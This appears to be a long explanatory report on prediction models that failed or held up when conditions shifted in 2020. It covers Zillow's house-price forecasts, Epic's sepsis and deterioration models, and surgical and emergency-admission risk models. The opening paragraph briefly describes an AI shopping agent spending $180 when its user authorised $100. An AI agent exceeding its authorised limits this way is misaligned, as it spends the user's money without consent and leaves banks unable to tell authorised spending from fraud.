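Agents also make it less clear what counts as fraud. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If a customer tells an agent to spend up to $100 and it spends $180, the customer may dispute the payment although no thief was involved. The bank must then decide whether to record the payment as fraud, and its next model will be trained on that decision.

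## Zillow's house-price forecasts

Zillow, an American property website, used forecasts to decide how much to pay for houses, which sold for about $400,000 each. A bad forecast could lose it far more than a bank loses by misjudging a card payment. Zillow closed its house-buying business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021, about 20 months after the first lockdowns, after buying thousands of homes for more than it expected to get back. The forecasts were only one cause of the closure.

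### How Zillow Offers worked

Zillow began buying homes in April 2018. It joined a small group of companies called instant buyers, or iBuyers, which included Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin. An owner asked for an offer online, and software estimated the home's value. Within hours, the company made a cash offer, with the expected cost of repairs deducted. After buying the home, the company repaired it and listed it for sale.

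Sellers accepted lower prices from iBuyers in exchange for a faster sale. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes in the same area. The companies resold homes for about 5% more than they had paid, and had to cover repairs and other costs from that difference.

Zillow's margin depended on how prices changed between purchase and resale. On an earnings call the day Zillow announced the closure, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead (Zillow, 2021). It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home while it grew.

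Suppose a home is worth $377,000 and local prices are rising 1.5% a month. A model that projects this growth forward predicts a resale price of $400,000 in four months. Repairs, upkeep and selling will cost $30,000, so the company pays $366,000 and expects to make $4,000, or 1%. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the home sells for $384,600 and the company loses $11,400. The home's value has risen by $7,600 since the purchase, but it sold for 3.9% less than forecast, a shortfall nearly four times the expected margin.

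If the model made the opposite error, expecting prices to grow 0.5% a month when they were rising 1.5%, the company would offer only about $350,600 for the same home. It would make $19,500 on each purchase, but few owners would accept the offer.

### From pause to closure

Zillow stopped buying homes when the pandemic began, so its pricing model did little damage in the weeks when Instacart's model was failing. Like many others, the company expected a stagnant market, according to Fortune (2022). Instead, annual growth in US home values rose from under 4% in February 2020 to over 13% in May 2021, Zillow economist Tucker (2021) told Congress in *J. Tucker Testimony*.

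Zillow's models underestimated this growth in early 2021, BloombergQuint reported, so the company made weak offers and missed out on homes. It bought 1,856 in the first quarter. The homes it bought gained value while it owned them, and in the second quarter it earned 5.76% on each home sold, before interest, nearly three times the upper limit of its target. The profit came partly from a forecasting error in Zillow's favour.

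Zillow then expanded quickly. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. The value of the homes on its books rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021, according to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021).

Price growth slowed in late summer, though prices did not fall. In October Zillow paused new purchases and blamed a labour shortage. Within weeks it was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

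On 2 November the board decided to close the business. Zillow's *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing to the US securities regulator, reports a $304.4 million write-down because the company had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to get for them after selling costs. The company expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million on homes it had already agreed to buy, and planned to cut about 25% of its workforce.

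The November forecast was too pessimistic. In its shareholder letter the following February, Zillow (2022) reported that it had sold 8,353 homes in the fourth quarter, against an expected 5,000 or so. Resale prices were higher than it had assumed, and further write-downs came to only $93 million. Before interest, Zillow still lost an average of $24,738 on each home sold that quarter, about 6.2% of the sale price. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

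Label delay, the wait between a prediction and its outcome, made the losses larger. Zillow (2021) found that the four largest iBuyers typically held the homes they sold in the third quarter for 94 days. At that pace, a company would learn in October whether it had paid too much in July, after another three months of purchases. Zillow was buying three homes for each one it sold, so it could not yet check most of its summer prices against a resale.

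### Why the errors did not cancel out

A pricing model makes two sorts of error. Some are specific to a house, such as a damp basement the software does not know about. Others affect every house at once, such as a wrong forecast of price growth. Buying more homes averages out the house-specific errors but does nothing to the shared one. If the typical house-specific error is h, the typical shared error is s and the company owns n homes, then

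typical error in the average price = √(s² + h²/n)

The table uses a house-specific error of 7% and a shared error of either zero or 3%.

| Homes owned | House-specific errors only | With a shared error of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 3.0% |

Zillow owned about 10,000 homes at the end of September 2021. At $400,000 each, they would be worth $4 billion. The typical error in forecasting their total value would be $120 million, or $2.8 million without the part of the error shared by all the homes.

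Growth therefore made Zillow's position riskier. Barton wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month. With three months between purchase and resale, the company would own 15,000 homes worth about $6 billion, and an error of 6% across all of them would cost $360 million. He told investors that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but it could not change how much capital it would have to risk to become large enough to make steady profits.

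Some of the shared error was local. According to the industry analysis, in Austin the typical home that iBuyers bought and resold in the third quarter sold for 7.7% less than they had paid, while in Raleigh it sold for 4.9% more. Buying in many cities spreads the risk of local errors, but it can't remove an error in the forecast of the national trend.

### Offers above the model's price

Barton blamed the market. He said that Zillow had been unable to forecast prices accurately "at different times in both directions", and by much more than it had modeled as possible. But part of the slowdown was foreseeable. In October 2021, Zillow (2021) quoted its own economist describing a seasonal cooldown that the company expected every autumn. Lambert (2021) reports in *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook* that about two weeks after the closure, Zillow raised its forecast for US home prices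 over the next year from 11.7% to 13.6%. This shows that the market had not crashed, but not that Zillow could have priced its purchases correctly, because a national figure for a whole year is easier to forecast than the price of one house in four months.

Chief financial officer Allen Parker said on the earnings call that the models had not kept up with rising prices in the first half of the year, that the company had decided to buy faster anyway, and that price growth had then slowed sharply. In June, Zillow had told investors that its pricing model now reacted more quickly to market trends. A model that adapts quickly to a boom will also project the boom further forward.

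Investors who sued Zillow put most of the blame on its managers. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which relies on former employees and Wall Street Journal reporting, alleges that in spring 2021 Zillow began a plan called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor. According to the complaint, staff added automatic increases, one of up to 7%, to the prices that analysts suggested. Zillow also raised its final offers by cutting the repair estimates it deducted from them. Contractors then turned down the badly paid jobs, and unrepaired homes piled up. Employees who complained that prices were too high were told that the model was working as intended.

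An increase of this kind can correct a model that prices homes too low, but it becomes an error if nobody removes it when the model catches up or price growth slows. The 7% maximum is close to the 6.2% that Zillow lost on each home in the fourth quarter. Nobody has published how often Zillow applied the full amount, so the increases could explain most of the loss or only a little of it.

Zillow had also weakened the checks that might have caught the problem. Property experts at its headquarters used to vet the software's offers, but BloombergQuint reported that the company scaled this back to send offers out faster. The Real Deal (2021) reported that Orchard, a start-up that also used software to value homes, had staff step in when there were too few comparable sales.

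In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the investor lawsuit, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true, but Parker's remarks confirm that the faster buying was deliberate.

### The seller's advantage

An owner can refuse an offer that is too low and accept one that is too high. A buyer can therefore overpay even if its model is right on average, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and a company offers its model's estimates, which are $380,000 for half of them and $420,000 for the other half. If 5 owners accept the low offer and 25 accept the high one, the company buys 30 homes at an average of about $413,300, which is 3.3% more than they are worth.

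Owners often know things that are missing from the data pricing software uses, such as the state of the house next door. Buchak and colleagues found signs of this in sales from before the pandemic. Recorded features such as size and location explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of iBuyers' homes, but only 68% for other sales, which suggests that ordinary buyers use information the algorithms lack. The iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price from recorded features. Among the homes they did buy, they earned the least on those that were relatively hard to price.

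A very hot market makes the problem worse. In Buchak and colleagues' simulation of such a market, homes sell so fast that a quick cash offer is worth little to most owners. Owners with good houses list them in the usual way, so a larger share of those who still want the offer have houses with hidden faults.

A jump in the share of owners who accept offers can be an early warning that the offers are too high, because it is visible long before any home is resold. Inman (2021) reported that, according to an employee in southern California, Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, while executives wanted 50% to 60%. Barton gave a much lower figure, about 10% of serious sellers over the life of the business. The two figures probably count different things, and the 74% comes from one anonymous person.

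### Opendoor and Offerpad

Opendoor bought more homes than Zillow in the same months, but its purchases grew more slowly. The table compares the two companies with the combined total for Opendoor, Zillow, Offerpad and Redfin. Opendoor's figures come from RISMedia (2021).

| 2021 | Zillow | Opendoor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes bought, second quarter | 3,805 | about 8,500 | 14,961 |
| Homes bought, third quarter | 9,680 | 15,181 | 27,244 |
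| Increase | 154% | 79% | 82% |
| Homes sold, third quarter | 3,032 | just under 6,000 | 10,728 |
| Homes bought per home sold | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The slowdown affected the whole industry. The median markup, the difference between the purchase price and the resale price, was 8.6% for homes the four companies bought in the first quarter, 6.7% for the second and 1.8% for the third. Zillow made about a third of the third-quarter purchases, so its own overpaying helped lower that quarter's figure, and the published data do not separate the companies.

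Opendoor and Offerpad nevertheless stayed in business. Offerpad, which was much smaller, made a small profit in 2021. Opendoor's chief financial officer told investors that the company had invested in forecasting and pricing since its founding, though she had an obvious interest in distancing it from Zillow. Despite its better forecasts, Opendoor also made very large losses in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and the housing market weakened.

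### The pandemic's part in the failure

The pandemic helped prices rise faster and contributed to the shortage of building workers, but the thin margins, the shared errors and the seller's advantage were part of the business before 2020. Zillow told regulators that the pandemic and the unusual housing market had "exacerbated" its problems.

If Zillow had bought only as many homes in the third quarter as in the first, and had overpaid by the same amount on each, its $304 million write-down would have been about $58 million. So even if the pandemic caused the entire pricing error, roughly four fifths of the write-down came from Zillow's decision to buy more homes. This estimate is rough because Zillow could not have bought so many homes without raising its offers.

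Zillow has not published the accuracy of its three-to-six-month forecasts for 2019. Without an ordinary year to compare with 2021, it isn't possible to tell how much of the pricing error came from the pandemic and how much from the model.

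## A sepsis warning system in 24 US hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Researchers tested it on patients from 2018 and 2019 and found that it predicted sepsis poorly. In spring 2020 its alerts multiplied and the University of Michigan switched them off, but nobody appears to have published the model's accuracy for those weeks.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that sepsis leads to 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States and that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors try to give fluids and antibiotics early, but the first signs of sepsis, such as a fever or a fast pulse, also occur in many other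 illnesses, so hospitals use software to flag patients for staff to check.

### How a score becomes an alert

Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores patients' records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts from a patient's record into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

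Here p is the risk of sepsis, each x is an item in the record, and each b is a weight that Epic estimated from past patients. The model is locked, meaning its weights stay fixed after release.

The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee that oversees clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospitals, explained in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. On Michigan's inpatient wards, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. Many other hospitals used a threshold of 5 or 6.

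The threshold of 6 is low because a missed case can be fatal. If the scores were well calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients who scored exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in the next six hours. If a patient with a predicted risk of 4% develops a fever, and the model gives fever a weight of 0.5, the predicted risk rises to 6.4% and the software raises an alert. A new disease that gives many patients a fever can therefore set off many alerts at once, whether or not those patients are developing sepsis.

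### The pause at Michigan

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many. Singh later said the nurses had described a number of alerts that "felt untenable". Label delay would have postponed any test of accuracy, but a nurse could notice the extra alerts during a single shift.

Singh and colleagues from three other health systems then checked whether other hospitals had seen the same rise. Their paper, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), uses the model's scores from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020. The hospitals belonged to the University of Michigan, NYU Langone Health in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. The researchers aligned the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They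 used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so each day's alert count equals the number of patients flagged.

The table shows daily averages for selected weeks. The last column shows how many alerts the hospitals would have had if the share of patients flagged had stayed at 9.4%, its level in the first row.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged | Alerts at the old rate |
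|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 953 |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 922 |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 806 |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 644 |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 622 |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% | 607 |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 613 |

Wong and colleagues mainly compared the weeks beginning 21 days before and 21 days after the first case. The number of patients fell 35%, while the number of alerts rose 43%. At the old rate of alerts per patient, the smaller population would have produced about 622 alerts a day, 331 fewer than before. The hospitals had 1,363, so the higher rate added 741 alerts a day. A nurse looking after five typical patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to one a day.

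The share of patients flagged had stayed close to 9% for the eight weeks before the first case, so the jump did not continue an earlier trend. Larger hospitals generally had an increase, while the change varied among smaller ones. Alerts were still rising when the data ended on 25 April.

### Sicker patients or spurious alerts

Wong and colleagues did not check which patients developed sepsis, so their study cannot show whether the extra alerts were correct. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. People recovering from planned operations rarely set off a sepsis alert, and without them the share of patients flagged rises even if the model works as before.

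The table puts a rough limit on how many of the extra alerts the missing patients can explain. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the hospitals three weeks after the first case would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced all 953 of the old alerts, a rate of 14%. The actual rate was 21%. The fall in patient numbers can therefore account for at most 331 of the 741 extra alerts a day, and the other 410 must have come from patients who scored higher than the people they replaced.

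The timing fits this split. By the second week after the first case, the number of patients in the hospitals had fallen by a third, but alerts were only 9% above their earlier level. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by 5%, while alerts rose by 44%. Cancelled operations cannot explain much of this later rise. The most likely cause is the growing number of COVID-19 patients, many of them gravely ill.

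Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blame the model in a *New England Journal of Medicine* letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They write that Michigan had to deactivate it because of "spurious alerting", which they attribute to changes in patients' demographic characteristics and in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The first would be covariate shift and the second concept drift. The second explanation is plausible, since a fever in April 2020 was much more likely to come from a virus than a fever the year before.

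But the letter includes no data on accuracy. It defines dataset shift as a drop in a system's performance caused by differences between new and old data. The data certainly changed at Michigan, which is a shift in the broader sense of the term, but nobody has shown that the model got worse as a result. Singh is an author of both the letter and the 24-hospital study, which came out four months later and is more cautious. It treats dataset shift as one possible cause and adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that lacks the staff to respond.

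Whether an alert about a COVID-19 patient is spurious also depends on the definition of sepsis. Severe COVID-19 is an infection that can damage organs, so it can meet a general definition. But Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, which is treated mainly with antibiotics. An alert could therefore be correct under the general definition and still prompt a nurse to do the wrong thing.

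### The model's accuracy before the pandemic

Another Michigan team that included Singh had earlier tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The AUROC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the software flagged 18% of the stays but identified only 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

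These figures show that spurious alerts were common at Michigan before COVID-19. They also show that an increase in sepsis alone cannot explain why the share of patients flagged more than doubled in the 24 hospitals in 2020. In 2018 and 2019 the software flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of patients without it, or 18% overall. If those two rates had stayed the same, the overall share would have risen only to 33% even if every patient had sepsis. The model must therefore have begun to flag a larger proportion of patients without sepsis, of patients with it, or of both. The comparison is rough, because the Michigan figures are per hospital stay and the 24-hospital figures are per day.

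Sicker patients would have this effect. The software is more likely to flag someone with severe pneumonia or heart failure than someone recovering from a knee operation, because the first looks more like a sepsis case. The two explanations therefore overlap, since a sicker population can by itself produce more false alarms. Precision did not necessarily fall, though, because it also depends on how common sepsis is. If the model came to flag 60% of patients with sepsis and 35% of the others, its precision would be 11% if sepsis were as common as before, but 21% if it had become twice as common.

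Evidence from other hospitals suggests that the model performs worse on sicker patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, where the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lower where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. If the same pattern holds over time within one hospital, the model probably ranked patients less accurately in April 2020, though a comparison between hospitals cannot confirm that.

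Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each side identified sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Billing codes can also change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after US health authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories.

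Another weakness is that the model uses antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that one measure of the model's performance dropped from 87% to 63% when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If doctors gave COVID-19 patients antibiotics as a precaution in 2020, those orders would have raised the patients' sepsis scores and may have added to the alerts.

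The 2018–2019 results suggest that few patients at Michigan missed an early warning because of the pause. Over those ten and a half months, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. A hospital with overstretched nurses had good reason to switch the alerts off, even if they were no less accurate than before.

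### The Deterioration Index

Epic also sells the Deterioration Index, a model that predicts whether a patient will get worse, and researchers did measure its accuracy during the first wave. Epic developed it on patients from three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016. Its score also runs from 0 to 100, and its inputs include age, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen level and laboratory results. Hospitals used it to help make decisions about COVID-19 patients before anyone had published an independent test of it.

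*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) tested the index on 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients at Michigan from 9 March to 20 May 2020. In 103 of these stays (26%), the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.79. Clinicians could not see the scores, so the scores could not have influenced treatment.

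At a score of 68.8 or more, the index flagged 14% of the stays with a precision of 74%. Half of the warnings came at least 24 hours before the patient deteriorated, but the index identified only 39% of the patients who deteriorated. The precision was high largely because deterioration was common. In an ordinary year at Michigan, about 4% of general ward patients deteriorated. If the index had caught the same proportion of them and raised false alarms at the same rate, its precision would have been only about 25%. Its scores also overestimated the risk when read as probabilities.

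*Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, 2021) includes a comparison with an earlier year, which is missing for the sepsis model. The index had an AUROC of 0.763 on 21,740 stays by Michigan patients in 2019 and 0.803 on 607 stays by COVID-19 patients in 2020. A rival model from Cummings's team, trained on patients from 2014 to 2018, went from 0.819 to 0.849. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the definition of deterioration differed slightly between the two groups, but neither model showed any sign of performing worse.

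These results weaken the argument that a model trained before 2020 was bound to fail on COVID-19 patients. The Deterioration Index predicts whether a patient will get worse, whatever the cause. Low oxygen and rapid breathing were danger signs before the pandemic and remained so in patients with COVID-19. The sepsis model has the narrower task of identifying one cause of severe illness among several with similar signs, and in 2020 COVID-19 became another common cause. The index also produced no alerts at Michigan, so it could not have overwhelmed the nurses as the sepsis model did.

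### Later versions

The Michigan hospital had resumed using the original sepsis model for alerts by the time it introduced a second version in November 2024. Other hospitals had kept using the original. According to the commentary on the model's dependence on clinicians' suspicions, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the independent tests of Epic's models. The original sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, so its poor performance was not limited to Michigan. The Deterioration Index averaged 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic's own tests imply.

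Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Retraining can adapt the model to a change in the patient population, but someone must still decide when a change is large enough to justify it.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits to four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Each health system had adapted the model to its own records. To make the results comparable, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

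| Health system | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. The new one was better everywhere, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss many cases. The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high because doctors could see the new model's alerts, and the orders for cultures and antibiotics that an alert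 prompts are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the second version at Mass General Brigham, one of the four systems in the 2020 study, on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They found no week-to-week decline in performance. Nothing in those six months was as disruptive as spring 2020, so the study provides little evidence of how the new version would perform in a similar disruption.

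Such scores can also make a model look better than it seems to the staff who receive its alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the second version, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first evaluated it in the usual way, with one score per stay. For patients with sepsis they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every correct one.

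They then checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours. The AUROC was lower, at 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. This method is closer to a nurse's experience, because a nurse has to judge each alert without knowing what will happen later in the stay.

Many hospitals try to limit the burden by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, a simulated eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that an early false alert can mute the software just before the patient develops sepsis.

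Hospitals have been slow to replace the original model. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

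## Hospital risk models tested before and during the pandemic

Researchers have tested hospital models other than Epic's on patients from before and during the pandemic. Several performed worse during the pandemic, others performed about the same, and one ranked patients slightly better. The results vary with what each model predicted, and some are based on very few patients.

### Deaths after surgery in Munich

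Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, studied models that estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital before an operation takes place. They used records of non-cardiac surgery at a Munich university hospital from June 2014 to October 2021, including only each patient's first operation. The models could use about 12,000 inputs, such as age, laboratory results, surgical codes and the amount of blood ordered.

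The mix of surgical patients changed in April and May 2020. Emergencies made up 23% of operations, up from 18% before, and the median age rose from 56 to 58. Among patients whom anaesthetists had rated for general health, the share with severe disease rose from 21% to 28%. The death rate rose only slightly, from 0.8% to 1.0%.

The researchers trained a neural network and an XGBoost model on data from before April 2020. XGBoost is the decision-tree method that Instacart also used. They then scored both models, unchanged, on each later period. They also trained a second version of each with the April and May patients added. Each pair of figures in the table gives AUROC, then AUPR. The first row shows scores on patients held back from training, who for the second versions include a few from the first wave.

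| Period | Patients | Deaths | XGBoost, old | XGBoost, refitted | Network, old | Network, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to March 2020 | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 / 0.144 | 0.923 / 0.142 | 0.942 / 0.187 | 0.877 / 0.080 |
| April to May 2020 | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 / 0.074 | – | 0.914 / 0.074 | – |
| June to September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 / 0.150 | 0.907 / 0.052 | 0.907 / 0.160 | 0.747 / 0.041 |
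| October 2020 to May 2021 | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 / 0.177 | 0.942 / 0.174 | 0.958 / 0.193 | 0.912 / 0.106 |
| June to October 2021 | 8,042 | 65 | 0.944 / 0.118 | 0.937 / 0.136 | 0.899 / 0.145 | 0.884 / 0.073 |

The old XGBoost model's AUPR halved in the first wave. Deaths were slightly more common than before, so a rarer outcome cannot explain the drop. By the summer its performance had recovered without retraining, and in the second wave it did at least as well as before the pandemic.

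At the threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died in the first wave, a slightly higher share than before. But it also raised more false alarms, flagging 10.6% of survivors, up from 7.3%. That was about 236 people, compared with 163 at the earlier rate.

With only 22 deaths, the size of the loss is very uncertain. Based on the published confidence intervals, XGBoost's AUROC could have fallen by anything from zero to about 0.08. The interval for the first-wave AUPR, 0.064 to 0.086, appears too narrow. It matches what a standard formula gives if all 2,251 patients count as evidence, but AUPR depends mainly on where the few deaths fall in the ranking. Using 22 in the formula instead gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.28, which includes the earlier score of 0.144. The rise in false alarms is better established because it is based on more than 2,000 survivors.

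### The case against early retraining

Between June and September 2020, the refitted XGBoost model had an AUPR of 0.052, about a third of the old model's 0.150. The refitted network had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.907 for the old network. Andonov and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not retrain models too early, because retraining on a temporary change can make predictions worse.

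The argument is reasonable in principle, because a model that learns from a few abnormal weeks may keep applying what it learned after conditions return to normal, as electricity forecasts did in the year after the French lockdown. But first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and their 22 deaths were 2.4% of the deaths in it, so they probably taught the models little, either right or wrong.

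The refitted network performed worse than the old one even before it was tested on new patients. On patients held back from training, 98% of whom had surgery before the pandemic, its AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.942 for the old network. A third network, trained on data up to October 2021, scored 0.885. Something seems to have gone wrong in fitting both newer networks, and the first wave is very unlikely to be the reason.

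Tuning may explain part of the difference for XGBoost too. The researchers tuned each version separately, and the old model used 587 of the available items while the refitted one used only 275, although their training data were almost the same. Isolating the effect of the first-wave patients would have required a control model refitted on the old data alone, with a new random split and new tuning.

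The refitted model also seems to have been tested on far fewer summer patients than the old one. It reportedly caught 46% of deaths. That share and the wide interval around it fit 6 out of 13 deaths, although 61 patients died in that period. The other published figures imply about 1,270 patients instead of 6,504. If the refitted model had flagged three more of the 13 patients who died, it would have caught a larger share of deaths than the old model did. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its second-wave figures for the refitted model fit 186 deaths, the total for the summer and the second wave combined.

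In the second wave, the refitted XGBoost model did about as well as the old one (0.942 and 0.944). If it had learned false relationships from the first wave, they should have kept harming its predictions, so the study is weak evidence that retraining came too early. It does show that a refitted model can be worse than the one it replaces. The researchers suggest comparing the old and new versions side by side for a while, which would catch a bad refit whatever its cause.

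### Building sturdier models in advance

The same group then studied whether it could have prepared a model for the pandemic. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used software that automatically builds and tunes models to train 269 of them on 102,666 surgical cases from June 2014 to December 2019. They tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020, 49 of whom died, and on the 2,251 patients from the first wave.

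The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the average AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07. The best group combined the predictions of several models, and its AUPR fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

The researchers then built 380 more models, giving older data less weight, training only on the last six months of 2019, or putting all numerical inputs on a common scale. None of these precautions prevented the loss. All three relied on data from before the pandemic, which held no information about how patients would change in April 2020. Rescaling also makes little difference to decision trees, which only compare each value with a cut-off.

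The test of the first precaution may not have been fair. The paper describes multiplying patients' input values by a weight that grew from near zero in 2014 to 1 at the end of 2019. Taken literally, this would make the model treat a 60-year-old who had surgery halfway through the period as a 30-year-old. The usual method leaves the values alone and gives earlier cases less weight when fitting the model.

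All the models were tested on the same 22 deaths as in the first study, so their large number does not make the loss in performance more certain. The significance tests compared models, not patients. They show that nearly every model did worse on this group, but cannot show that another group of first-wave patients would have given the same result.

The starting score may also have been unusually high. The average AUPR was only 0.12 on the patients from 2014 to 2019 whom the software used to check its progress. A fall from 0.12 to 0.07 is about 40%, compared with the 69% that the researchers report.

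### Emergency admissions

Models that predict whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed have far more outcomes to learn from. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained an XGBoost model on 40,309 visits to the emergency department in Southampton, England, starting in April 2019. Its inputs included age, means of arrival, main complaint, medical history and vital signs. Its AUROC was 0.856 on the next 37,367 visits, up to the UK's lockdown on 23 March 2020, and 0.826 on the 4,726 visits from then until the end of April. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the drop was probably real, though small.

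AUPR rose over the same period, but only because a much larger share of the patients who still came to the department needed admission. The model's false-alarm rate rose among patients who went home.

Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether the link between inputs and admission had changed or whether more of the patients were of kinds the model had always predicted poorly. Far fewer people walked in with wounds and minor injuries. Such patients are probably easy to recognise as low-risk, so the drop in their numbers alone could have lowered the AUROC.

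One cause was that the record system at first had no "COVID-19" category for a patient's complaint, so staff chose vague ones such as "unwell adult". The main complaint became less useful to the model, while breathing rate and signs such as low oxygen became more useful. After the hospital added the category, a model trained earlier could only treat it as missing information.

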